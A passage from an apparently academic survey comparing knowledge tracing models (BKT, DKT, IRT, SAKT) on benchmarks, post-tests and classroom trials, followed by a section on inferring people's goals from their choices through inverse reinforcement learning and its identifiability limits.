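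This does not affect ordinary BKT, which processes each skill separately, so the two rows never appear in the same sequence. The error therefore favoured the neural network. Khajah and colleagues reproduced DKT's original score on ASSISTments, which suggests that their data still contained the duplicates. If so, DKT's remaining lead of 0.03 there may not be real. Extended BKT's score of 0.90, which they got by labelling the rows by exercise instead of by skill, may also be inflated, because copies of an answer would share an exercise label and BKT could exploit them too.

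A safer way to test a model is to predict each of a question's skills using only earlier questions and average those predictions. But this is slow, and a model can still learn to copy answers during training. Badran and Preisach instead hide the answer wherever a later row could copy it, both in training and in testing. They report that their method improved the accuracy of DKT and three other neural models. They also gave the models information about how recently the student had met each skill, so the improvement isn't entirely due to preventing leakage.

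### A test-scoring model without learning

Wilson and colleagues compared DKT with item response theory (IRT), a method of scoring tests that dates from the 1950s. IRT gives each student an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β. The chance of a right answer is Φ(θ − β), where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Wilson and colleagues re-estimated the student's ability after every answer, using all the answers so far.

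Versions of IRT matched or beat DKT on all three datasets: cleaned ASSISTments data, 3.7 million steps from a Carnegie Learning algebra course, and about a million answers from Knewton's own platform. The best version also used information about which problems belonged together.

Basic IRT assumes that a student's ability never changes and ignores the order of the answers. On the ASSISTments and Carnegie Learning data, it performed about as well as a version that let ability change over time. Like the shuffle control, this result suggests that a model can score well on these records without using any information about learning. On Knewton's data, letting ability change did help.

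The comparison wasn't entirely fair to DKT. Training it on individual problems took too much computing power for the two larger data sets, so Wilson and colleagues gave it broader labels than they gave IRT. Their results show that IRT was the better choice with the computers they had, but a neural network might have done better if it had been given the same information.

### The case for the neural models

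Khajah and colleagues accepted that DKT had advantages. It needed very little analysis of how students learn, whereas BKT matched it only after they had identified several weaknesses and fixed each one separately. Neural networks can also use other information, such as the text of a problem, without a new theory of how it affects the answer.

The networks have also improved since 2015. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, got better predictions by simplifying the part of DKT that turns the hidden state into probabilities, in some cases with fewer parameters. BKT has improved too. In *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, Khajah reports extended versions that came within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight data sets.

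Some of the strongest evidence for neural models comes from Khan Academy. In *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* (2025), Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues trained two networks on 114 million answers from about 564,000 students in a sixth-grade mathematics course. One was an LSTM like Piech and colleagues' model. The other used self-attentive knowledge tracing (SAKT), which weights each answer in the sequence directly instead of first compressing the answers into a hidden state. Both had an AUC of 0.81 on students not in the training data.

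Yamkovenko and colleagues also trained both networks and a basic IRT model on a smaller set of students with long records, and tested them on the last quarter of each student's answers. The LSTM scored 0.79, SAKT 0.77 and IRT 0.74. This differs from Wilson and colleagues' result, perhaps partly because the two studies updated IRT differently. Yamkovenko and colleagues fixed their estimate of each student's ability after the first three-quarters of the record, while the networks continued to receive new answers. Wilson and colleagues updated IRT after every answer.

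### First answers

In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (June 2026) examined when neural models' advantage appears. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found it mainly in students' first few answers on a skill. The new study repeated the analysis on 390,509 newer ASSISTments answers from 4,743 students, covering the four most practised skills.

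They tested BKT, DKT and two other models. Performance factors analysis (PFA) predicts a student's next answer from the number of right and wrong answers the student has given on that skill. The dynamic key-value memory network (DKVMN) is a neural model that learns its own set of concepts and stores a separate record for each.

| AUC at each attempt on a skill | BKT | PFA | DKT | DKVMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
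| First | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| Second | 0.659 | 0.657 | 0.698 | 0.702 |
| Third | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| Eighth | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.759 |

The gap at the first attempt arises because DKT can use the student's answers on other skills, while BKT predicts the same chance of success for everyone who hasn't yet tried a skill. BKT therefore can't rank one student above another, and its AUC should be 0.5. The value of 0.482 probably arises because the researchers fitted the model separately for five groups of students, each time using the other four groups. If one group does unusually well, the other four have a lower average, so the model's prediction for that group is slightly too low.

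This information could help a tutor decide where to start a new topic. But it comes from how the student does in general and on related skills, and a simple measure of ability might supply much of it. DKT's lead over BKT was only 0.029 by the third attempt and 0.019 by the eighth.

Zhang, Baker and colleagues attribute the neural models' overall advantage largely to these early answers. This may overstate their effect in the new data, where students did an average of 26 problems per skill. The first two answers make up only about 8% of that record, and the neural models were still slightly ahead at the eighth attempt. Early answers probably mattered more in the older ASSISTments data, where students typically left a skill after three right answers in a row.

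### Models that age

Researchers usually test a model on students from the same period as those used to fit it, but a school may use the model for years. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) studied how models perform over time, using records from an online learning platform for the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. They drew ten samples of 50,000 student assignments from each year, fitted models to one year's samples, and tested them on data from the same year and later years.

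The table gives the straight lines they fitted to the results. One version of SAKT used skill labels, and the other used individual exercises.

| Model | Parameters | AUC in the same year | Change in AUC per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT with forgetting | 2,012 | 0.84 | −0.010 |
| DKT | 734,026 | 0.74 | −0.020 |
| SAKT with skills | 262,982 | 0.88 | −0.028 |
| SAKT with exercises | 12,400,658 | 0.92 | −0.049 |

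Both versions of SAKT began well ahead of BKT but fell behind it after about two years. Size alone doesn't explain the decline, because DKT has more parameters than the skill-based version of SAKT but lost accuracy more slowly. Lee and colleagues suspect that SAKT relied on long-range patterns, such as the order in which schools taught the skills, and that these changed from year to year. They didn't test this explanation, and the period includes the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic.

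DKT did much worse than BKT here, even in the same year, which is odd because it was ahead in Zhang, Baker and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues' version of BKT allowed forgetting, which may have helped it. The ranking of models evidently depends on the version of each model, the data and how the data are prepared, so a school would be unwise to choose a model based on a single published AUC.

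### What AUC can't show

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a model makes predictions for five students, and we then halve every prediction:

| Student | Prediction | Halved prediction | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.96 | 0.48 | Right |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.45 | Right |
| Cara | 0.70 | 0.35 | Wrong |
| Dev | 0.60 | 0.30 | Right |
| Ella | 0.30 | 0.15 | Wrong |

There are six ways to pair a student who was right with one who was wrong. The model gives the student who was right the higher prediction in every pair except Dev and Cara, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving the predictions doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. But a tutor that lets students move on once their predicted chance of success reaches 0.95 would let Ana move on under the original predictions, and would never let anyone move on under the halved ones, because no halved prediction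 can exceed 0.5.

Other scores do change when we halve the predictions. For example, the average squared gap between the prediction and the answer, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, rises from 0.15 to 0.24. Even a good score of this kind wouldn't show that BKT's estimates of knowledge are accurate, because the log contains only answers.

Lee and colleagues' results include a real example of a model whose ranking held up better than its probabilities. They also calculated log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the student's actual response. Lower is better. For the exercise-based version of SAKT, log loss rose by about 0.3 over four years, from about 0.31. In the final year, students got 66% of questions right, so a model that predicted 0.66 for every answer would have had a log loss of 0.64. By then, SAKT's probabilities were hardly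 better than this constant prediction, although its AUC was still around 0.75.

The Khan Academy study found a different weakness in the LSTM, which correctly predicted 90% of right answers but only 48% of wrong ones at a cut-off of 0.5. Of 1,000 typical answers, 290 would be wrong, and the model would have predicted that about 150 of those were right. Raising the cut-off would catch more wrong answers, but it would also misclassify more right ones. A school can't determine from an AUC of 0.81 where to set the cut-off or which kind of mistake is worse.

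The model was worst at predicting isolated mistakes. It predicted a smaller share of a student's wrong answers when more of them followed a right answer (the correlation across students was −0.78). Adding layers or the text of the questions didn't help. Yamkovenko and colleagues suggest that many of these mistakes may be momentary slips by capable students. If so, no model could predict them, and AUC has a ceiling below 1.

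AUC also doesn't measure predictions about questions the student wasn't given. A tutor needs those predictions to choose what to set next, but DKT's training doesn't directly check them either. In *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that DKT predicts recorded answers accurately, but that in live use its predictions for skills are often inconsistent.

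Yamkovenko and colleagues tested this with two invented students. Both got seven questions on ratios right and seven on negative numbers wrong, but in opposite orders. SAKT's predictions for ratios fell when the first student began getting negative numbers wrong. Some drop might be reasonable, because students who struggle with one topic tend to struggle with others. But the predictions also depended on which topic came first, and a teacher would probably expect two students with the same answers to get the same assessment.

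### Judging the networks by a post-test

DKT was built to predict a student's next answer in the program, but schools want to know what the student can do outside it. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren wrote in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) that, as far as they knew, none of the dozens of papers on DKT and its successors had checked the models against students' knowledge outside the learning system. They made this check with 598 sixth-graders who had practised decimals in a tutoring program and then taken a 43-question post-test on four skills.

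They first had to turn DKT's predictions into an estimate of knowledge. For each student and skill, they averaged the predicted chance of a right answer on every problem the student had attempted over the whole period of practice. They also tried this averaging with BKT and PFA and compared it with the usual method of taking the final estimate. The table gives the correlations with post-test scores.

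| Model and estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Sequences | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, average | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PFA, average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| DKT, average | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, average | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

DKT did much better than BKT's usual final estimate on two skills, slightly better on sequences and about the same on addition. But PFA, which has only a few parameters per skill, did as well as DKT once Scruggs and colleagues averaged its predictions as they had DKT's, and none of the differences between the two models was statistically significant. Averaging more than doubled PFA's typical correlation, so most of DKT's apparent advantage over the older models' final estimates came from averaging rather than the network. There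 is stronger evidence of a neural advantage for DKVMN, which did significantly better than averaged PFA on ordering and addition.

*Module 4*, a set of teaching materials on deep knowledge tracing, describes a similar result from a 2023 study by Scruggs and colleagues. Estimates built from BKT's predictions of correct answers did better than BKT's own estimates of skill.

It seems strange that an average over all of practice beat the most recent estimate, because the average includes answers from before the student had learned the material. This may be partly because, for three of the four skills, nearly all the final estimates were close to 0 or 1, although few students got every post-test question right or every one wrong. The average still distinguished between a student who was right from the start and one who reached the same final estimate after many mistakes. But averaging also helped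 with ordering decimals, where the final estimates weren't mostly close to 0 or 1.

The average may also work because it reflects general ability, which affects post-test scores too. One check would be whether each student's percentage of right answers during practice predicted the post-test as well as the models did. If so, the models would have added little. Scruggs and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that baseline.

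Like AUC, correlation also doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low. Halving every estimate of knowledge would leave all the correlations in the table unchanged. The correlations show that students with higher estimates tended to do better on the test, but not how high an estimate should be before a tutor stops practice. Setting that threshold would require comparing predicted scores with actual scores, as Corbett and colleagues did when they found that BKT's predictions were consistently too high.

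## What happens to students when the estimate is wrong

Students stop practicing too soon if a tutor overestimates their knowledge, and waste time on problems they don't need if it underestimates their knowledge. When Corbett and Anderson introduced BKT, they found that these two errors affected different students. Those who made few mistakes got more practice than they needed and did better on the test than the model predicted. Those who made many mistakes got more practice than the others, but still not enough, and did worse than predicted.

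This happens because the parameters are averages for a group. A quick learner is more likely than average to learn at each attempt, so the estimate lags behind what the student knows. For a slow learner, the estimate is too high.

### Unequal scores after mastery

*Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (Corbett, Anderson and colleagues, 1994) reports that among programming students who had worked to mastery in a tutor, those who made more errors along the way tended to score lower on the test (the correlation was −0.64). If they had all really mastered the skills, their error rates shouldn't have predicted their scores. BKT couldn't predict these differences because its estimates were all above 0.95 by then, so its predicted scores were nearly identical.

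They then tested a version of the tutor that adjusted the parameters for each student, based on the number of mistakes so far. Of the 20 university students who took part, 19 needed between 0 and 26 extra exercises and one needed 98. On the main test of the new method, students got 76% of exercises right, compared with a predicted 87%. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.31, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few students. The correlation between error rate and test score was −0.63, so a simple count of mistakes was still a better guide to who was struggling.

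Guessing ability matters as well as learning speed. A student who is unusually good at guessing makes few mistakes and gets an estimate that is too high, whereas a quick learner gets one that is too low.

### Slow and fast learners in simulation

Doroudi and Brunskill measured the effect of averaging by simulating two groups of students who learn exactly as BKT assumes. Slow learners had a 0.05 chance of learning the skill at each attempt, and fast learners had a 0.3 chance. No student knew the skill at the start, and the guess and slip rates were both 0.2. A single BKT model fitted to an equal mix of the two groups had a learning rate of 0.096.

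They then used several rules to decide when 5,000 students of each type should stop. In the table, "extra" means the average number of problems students did after learning the skill.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners passed without the skill | Fast learners passed without the skill | Extra problems, slow | Extra problems, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BKT model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
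| The true BKT model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

One example of how the gap arises is a student who gets the first four problems right. Under the shared model, the probability that this student knows the skill is 0.97, so practice ends. With the true parameters, the probability is 0.99 for a fast learner but 0.84 for a slow one. Slow learners are less likely to have learned the skill by then, so a larger share of those who get all four right were lucky.

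Using the true models nearly removes the gap, and Doroudi and Brunskill say the remaining one-percentage-point difference isn't systematic. More fast learners move on without the skill than under the shared model, but fast learners do about two fewer unnecessary problems each.

The rule of three right answers in a row, which ASSISTments has used, has no parameters to fit but is even worse for slow learners. A student who lacks the skill has only a 1 in 125 chance of guessing any given three problems correctly. But slow learners need an average of 20 problems to learn the skill, and fast learners three or four, so slow learners get many more chances at a lucky run. Requiring five in a row nearly fixes this in the simulation, but students then do about ten unnecessary problems each. Real students may be harder to judge. Khan Academy found that even after ten right answers in a row, students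 who had taken longer to get there were more likely to miss the next question.

Despite these errors, adapting practice to the student is far better than giving everyone the same amount. Doroudi and Brunskill calculated that a fixed amount of practice would have to include about 46 extra problems per student, on average, to narrow the gap between fast and slow learners as much as the shared BKT model does with about five. After ten problems, 97% of fast learners have the skill, but it takes nearly 60 for 95% of slow learners to have it.

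These comparisons depend on what counts as fair. Doroudi and Brunskill want both groups to reach the same level of knowledge, even if one group needs longer. Someone who wanted both groups to waste the same amount of time would prefer the shared model to the true ones, because it gives each group about five extra problems.

Many parameter errors do less damage than this. Slater and Baker simulated 5,000 students and compared the point where each one learned a skill with the point where BKT detected it, after allowing for the answers BKT needs to become confident. Even with the true parameters, the difference had a standard deviation of about 1.4 problems. It stayed at about 1.4 when they set initial knowledge anywhere from 0.01 to 0.75 instead of its true value of 0.25. Setting the guess rate at 0.01 when it was really 0.10 doubled the standard deviation to 2.9. But a standard deviation doesn't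 measure errors that are the same for everyone, so it would be zero if a tutor stopped every student exactly three problems too early.

### Gradual learners who pass at 49%

Separate parameters for each group can't help much when the model is wrong about how students learn. Doroudi and Brunskill repeated the test with the gradual learners they had simulated using the additive factor model. When BKT classified these students as having mastered the skill, slow learners had an average chance of only 0.49 of getting the next problem right, and fast learners 0.60. These chances were low because, with inflated slip rates, BKT counts being right a little more than half the time as mastery.

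Fitting a separate BKT model to each group worsened the results for both, to 0.45 for slow learners and 0.56 for fast ones, and left the gap at 0.11. This may be why personal adjustments did so little for the programming students, although that small study doesn't show whether the model of learning was wrong or the adjustments were poorly estimated.

Doroudi and Brunskill also built a tutor around the additive factor model. It estimated each student's ability and learning rate from their answers and ended practice when the predicted chance of success reached 0.95. Both groups reached that level, as expected, because the model was now correct. They don't report how much practice this took, but their formula implies about 99 problems for a slow learner of average ability and 50 for a fast one. Few schools could spend that much time on a single skill. For these students, a tutor with an accurate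 model would mostly show that the lessons weren't working well enough.

### Missing answers after mastery

A tutor's decisions also determine what data it collects. Once its estimate reaches 0.95, the tutor stops asking questions on the skill, so it collects no more answers that could show the estimate was wrong.

Suppose 60 students in a class of 100 know a skill. Students who know it get 95% of problems right, and the others get 30% right. If everyone did another problem, 69% would get it right. But suppose the tutor has already moved on 50 of the students who know the skill. Of the 50 who remain, about 43% will get the next problem right. A plot of the percentage of right answers at each attempt would show a sharp drop, although nobody had forgotten anything.

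Fitting whole sequences by maximum likelihood still gives the right parameters if BKT is correct, the records are long enough, and the decision to stop depends only on the recorded answers. Fitting the average curve doesn't work even under these conditions. When a single model covers slow and fast learners, fitting whole sequences can also mislead, because the later answers come mostly from slow learners.

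The same problem can occur within a set of exercises. In the programming tutor, Corbett and colleagues dropped each rule from the extra exercises once a student had mastered it. With fewer rules left, students could more easily guess which one to apply, or learn a shortcut based on how the exercises looked. Right answers then became weaker evidence of knowledge, but the model's guess rate stayed the same. Corbett and colleagues suggested keeping mastered rules in the exercises, though this would make practice longer.

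Premature mastery can easily go unnoticed, as a programming error in a study by Zhang and MacLellan shows. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021) compared ways of ending practice, using 30 software agents that learned fraction arithmetic from examples and feedback. The BKT tutors set about seven problems or fewer of each type, compared with 16 to 24 under a rule that required three correct answers in a row. A separate model of the agents' answers suggested that they hadn't mastered the skills under BKT, even though it had looked efficient because practice seemed to end just as learning levelled off. On one skill, some agents stopped after the third problem, when the error rate was 77%.

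The cause was a bug. Whenever an agent answered any step of a problem, the code updated the estimates for every skill in that type of problem. Carnegie Mellon's summer workshops had used the same code for two years without anyone noticing the bug.

### Trials with real students

Better estimates should lead to better decisions about practice, but only trials can show how much students gain. The developers of the Cognitive Tutors reported large benefits from the programs as a whole. According to Corbett and colleagues, students finished problems in as little as a third of the usual time and scored up to a letter grade higher on tests. These are the best results, not averages. The tutors also gave hints and immediate feedback, and the school versions came with complete courses and teacher training, so even a perfect trial of the whole package couldn't separate the benefit of knowledge tracing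 from the rest.

*Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, a handbook chapter, cites experiments in support of both the feedback and the choice of problems by estimated mastery. In one, from 1989, students scored higher when the tutor gave them extra exercises until they reached mastery. However, the extra practice alone could explain the benefit, as in the later comparison of Lisp students.

Trials of adaptive sequences allow a better comparison, because both groups can do the same amount of work. Researchers often compute these sequences by reinforcement learning, which uses data to find the decisions that earn the highest total reward. By the end of 2018, they had run about 40 controlled experiments. In 21, a computed sequence beat all the alternatives. In four it helped only weaker students, and in four it beat some alternatives but not others. There was no clear difference in ten,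 and in one an alternative did better.

The computed sequence succeeded mostly with simple material. With vocabulary and other independent facts, it outperformed the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments, often with the help of a psychological model of forgetting. With topics that build on one another, as in mathematics, no experiment found it better than all the alternatives. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for at least some students, 17 compared the sequence only with weak alternatives, namely a random order or other sequences with no record of working well.

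In Atkinson's 1972 vocabulary experiment, students' own judgement helped them learn, but less than the model did. Students who chose which words to study did 53% better than those who got words at random, while those who followed the model's computed sequence did 108% better.

The choice of reward matters as much as the model. A tutor that has students practise each skill until the estimate reaches 0.95 is, in effect, maximising the number of high estimates. This is a good goal only if students with high estimates know the skills. Otherwise, a tutor that is better at maximising the reward could choose questions that raise the estimate without teaching anything.

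### A policy that won only in simulation

Simulations let researchers compare teaching policies before trying them on students, but the results can depend on which model generates the simulated answers. If the same model was used to design the policy, the test is too easy. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes simulating each policy with several models of how students learn and preferring a policy that does well under all or most of them. The method followed a trial of a fractions tutor in which adaptive policies had looked better in simulation but did no better with real students.

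The developers of the fractions tutor used the new method to choose another policy, which started with the problems that previous students had finished fastest and skipped any problem whose skills BKT rated as mastered. The models predicted that students would score between 0.31 and 2.23 points higher on a 16-point test than with a standard sequence, and most predicted a gain of at least one point. In a trial with 220 pupils aged about nine to eleven, the group using the new policy averaged 7.97 and the standard group 8.12. The new policy's group had improved slightly more since the pre-test, by 1.55 points against 1.32, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

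The pupils differed from those in the earlier data, and the models were wrong about how long problems would take. Earlier pupils had finished some problems quickly because they reached them after a lot of practice. When the new policy put those problems first, pupils took much longer. In every model, a problem took the same time wherever it came in the sequence, so testing several models couldn't reveal the mistake.

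Researchers can sometimes test a new policy without simulated students. If earlier students got activities at random, researchers can find those who happened to get the activities the policy would have chosen, and weight their results to represent everyone. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations* (2014) reports using a method of this kind to choose policies for an educational game. In a test with 2,000 students, the best adaptive policy raised achievement by 32%, but achievement was measured by the number of levels completed, which isn't the same as learning.

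This approach requires no model of learning, but it needs a lot of data when a policy makes many decisions. With two equally likely options at each of ten steps, only about one student in 1,000 follows any particular path.

Other systems learn which help works while students are using them. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a scheduler that needed no skill labels or earlier course data. It compared favourably with two other ways of assigning work on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout taken together. Schmucker (2025) describes a tutor that uses past results to choose between hints and explanations after a wrong answer. A tutor can choose help this way without estimating exactly what each student knows, but it still needs a good measure of whether the help worked.

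### Acting on a doubtful estimate

The simplest precaution is to raise the mastery threshold. With guess and slip rates of 0.2, each right answer multiplies the odds that a student knows the skill by four, so moving from 0.95 to 0.99 takes only one or two more right answers. This reduces errors with little extra practice if the model is roughly correct, but it helps much less if the model is wrong. For the gradual learners, requiring five right answers in a row instead of three raised the slow group's chance of success from 0.47 to 0.67, which is still poor. A higher threshold also keeps students longer on problems that aren't teaching them anything. The student who did 98 extra exercises might have been better off with a teacher's help.

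The right threshold depends on how much a skill is worth compared with the student's time. Another problem teaches the skill with probability (1 − P(L)) × P(T), since the student must not know it yet and must then learn it. If knowing the skill is worth V problems' worth of time, another problem is worthwhile as long as

(1 − P(L)) × P(T) × V > 1

This calculation leaves out the value of seeing the next answer. At a threshold of 0.95, it implies that V is 400 for Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners and about 67 for their fast learners. If a tutor used the same V for both groups, it would end practice at a lower estimate for slow learners, because each problem helps them less. That would save time but widen the gap in knowledge, so a school has to decide which matters more.

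Tutors can also require several models to agree before ending practice. The shared model and the fast-learner model would both end practice after four right answers, but the slow-learner model would require a fifth. Waiting for all three would give fast learners about one extra problem and slow learners some protection from moving on too early after a lucky start. But all three are versions of BKT, so requiring them to agree doesn't protect against errors caused by gradual learning.

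Doroudi and Brunskill tested their tutor, which was based on the additive factor model, on simulated students who learned as BKT assumes. Only 0.2% of slow learners and 0.02% of fast learners moved on without the skill, so this tutor worked under both accounts of learning. However, the average slow learner did 19 unnecessary problems and the average fast learner did 10. Doroudi and Brunskill had also lowered the tutor's threshold to 0.8 because they knew that a slip rate of 0.2 made higher accuracy impossible, a limit nobody would know in advance with real students.

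When it's unclear whether a student has learned a skill, the best response is sometimes to ask more questions. A short test after practice is better evidence than a run of right answers during practice, because the test gives students only one chance at a lucky run. On a three-question test, a student with a 0.49 chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right only 12% of the time, compared with 86% for a student with a 0.95 chance. The test would still send 14% of the stronger students back for practice they didn't need, and it would add three questions per skill for every student, or 150 for a course with 50 skills.

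Testing a random sample of students takes much less time than testing all of them. It can't catch every student who moved on too early, but it gives developers the answers missing from the log, so they can find out how often the tutor is wrong and for which students. The questions should come some time after practice and look different from the practice problems. Otherwise, students could pass by using the same shortcuts that made the tutor overestimate what they knew.

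## Inferring goals from choices: inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

A tutoring system can check a doubtful estimate of what a student knows by asking more questions, because its designers know the right answers. There is no answer key for what a person wants, so a helper usually has to infer someone's goals from their choices. Those choices also depend on how good the person is at pursuing their goals.

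### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a person's goals from their choices. It starts with the person's behaviour and looks for a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from rewards to behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of the method. Engineers may only want a robot to imitate someone, in which case the inferred goals can differ from the person's real ones as long as the robot behaves well. They may instead want to know what the person is trying to achieve, as a helper does, and then the inferred goals have to be the real ones.

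The method needs an observation model that links goals to actions. Some researchers assume that people always choose the best option, but people make mistakes, so a common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often:

P(choosing a) = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ the sum, over every available action b, of exp(β × Q(b))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after action a if they act as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly value affects choice. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the best option. With only two options, the formula becomes

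P(choosing A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

A third common model adds a preference for plans that leave room for error. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a slow direct train because they might miss a connection on a faster route.

### A choice made 73% of the time

Suppose a commuter takes the train (A) rather than the bus (B) on 73% of mornings. If the train is worth $1 more to them and their rationality is 1, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. If the train is worth $2 more and their rationality is 0.5, the product of the value difference and rationality is still 1, so the formula still gives 0.73.

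An assistant could book the train every morning for a fee of $0.40. According to the model, any bus ride is a mistake, so the booking is worth 27% of the difference in value between the train and the bus. That is $0.27 in the first case, which doesn't cover the fee, and $0.54 in the second, which does.

The recorded choices also fit a commuter who prefers the bus but reliably chooses the option they value less. If the bus is worth $1 more to them, the value difference is −1, and multiplying it by a rationality parameter of −1 again gives 1.

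| Extra value of the train | Rationality | Predicted share of train mornings | Value of always taking the train | Value after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 73% | $0.27 | −$0.13 |
| $2 | 0.5 | 73% | $0.54 | $0.14 |
| −$1 | −1 | 73% | −$0.27 | −$0.67 |

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem of scale in games with several agents. Assuming the wrong level of randomness in the players' choices makes the inferred rewards systematically too large or too small.

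### Why a longer record doesn't help

The rationality parameter plays much the same role as guess and slip in BKT. A commuter who prefers the train but takes the bus on 27% of mornings has, in effect, a slip rate of 0.27. But BKT is identifiable from whole sequences of answers, because a student who knows a skill tends to keep getting it right. The commuter's choices are independent, with the same probabilities every morning. Every row of the table therefore gives a 53% chance of two train mornings in a row, and all three rows also give the same probability for any longer sequence. Ten years of records would give a very precise estimate of the 73% but would not show which row is correct.

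The two cases differ because a student in BKT either knows a skill or doesn't, so there is no amount of knowledge to trade off against the slip rate. A preference, however, has a strength, which the formula multiplies by the rationality parameter.

BKT has a case similar to the third row. If nobody learns, researchers have to assume that the students with more right answers have the skill. This assumption is safe because the tutor's designers decided which answers were right. Assuming that rationality is positive settles the commuter's case in the same way, but there is no independent record of which mornings were mistakes.

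A similar ambiguity can arise between two motives. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Suppose the second player rejects any offer of less than 20%. They may dislike unfairness, or they may want a reputation for refusing low offers. In Clifton's model, only the sum of the two motives affects their decisions. One candidate explanation puts 0.15 on fairness and 0.05 on reputation, and the other reverses these numbers.

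Suppose the proposer now makes an offer in a game that both players know is a one-off, so reputation no longer matters. Under the fairness explanation, fairness is worth 0.15 to the second player, who will reject anything below 15%. Under the reputation explanation, it is worth only 0.05, and they will accept just over 5%. Watching earlier games, however many, has not changed the proposer's probabilities for the two explanations. A proposer who began 90% sure of the reputation explanation expects about 0.855 from the low offer (a 90% chance of keeping 95%) and 0.85 from the safer one, so they make the low offer and get nothing if the fairness explanation is true. A proposer who began with even odds would make the safer offer. Considering both explanations can therefore prevent a bad decision even when no data can distinguish them.

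### Accurate predictions and wrong goals

So far, the formula for the commuter's choices has been correct. Suppose instead that the commuter takes the train on every dry morning and the bus on every wet one, and that 27% of mornings are wet. A model that leaves out the weather still predicts the right share of train journeys, but it treats the bus mornings as mistakes, although the commuter makes none. If the bus is worth $2 more to them than the train when it rains, booking the train every day costs them an average of $0.54 a morning, plus the fee.

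Here the model is misspecified, so more data from similar mornings won't correct the inference. The commuter model would also fail in a drier town, where it would predict too many bus journeys, and a week of rain would be enough to show that it is wrong. This suggests that a better test than accuracy on similar records is whether the inferred goals also predict choices in very different circumstances, including those that the helper's own actions bring about.

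That test can reveal a missing cause, such as the weather, but it can't separate a person's goals from their biases, because different combinations of the two can predict the same behaviour in every situation.

### Why simplicity doesn't separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the helper has data on what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any real helper could have. They model the person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases.

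For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. It even fits three explanations that nobody would take seriously:

- The person has no goals, and the planner simply lists what they do.
- The person is perfectly rational, and their only goal is to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst option.

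When many explanations fit the same behavior, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps.

Any planner and reward function that fit a person also generate the person's behaviour, since a short instruction can run the planner on the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations takes only a few lines to construct from a program for the behaviour, so all three are close to the minimum length. The final step in the argument is that a sensible explanation is longer, because it has to include facts that the behaviour doesn't settle, such as which choices were mistakes and how bad they were.

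They support this last step with research on anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to include the exact size of this bias for each person and product. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

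Critics can reasonably object to this step. Physical laws and starting conditions describe events more briefly than a list of everything that happens, and goals and biases may similarly provide the shortest description of human behaviour. If so, the sensible explanation could be as short as the absurd ones, or slightly shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann present the step as a conjecture and defend it with evidence, not a proof.

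The objection doesn't help with reversed goals, though. If we negate every reward in a sensible explanation and have the planner minimize instead of maximize, the behaviour stays the same and the program's length changes by only a few symbols. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the commuter likes the train or likes the bus and always chooses badly, and have to rely on assumptions about people instead.

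Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Added assumptions, known values and questions

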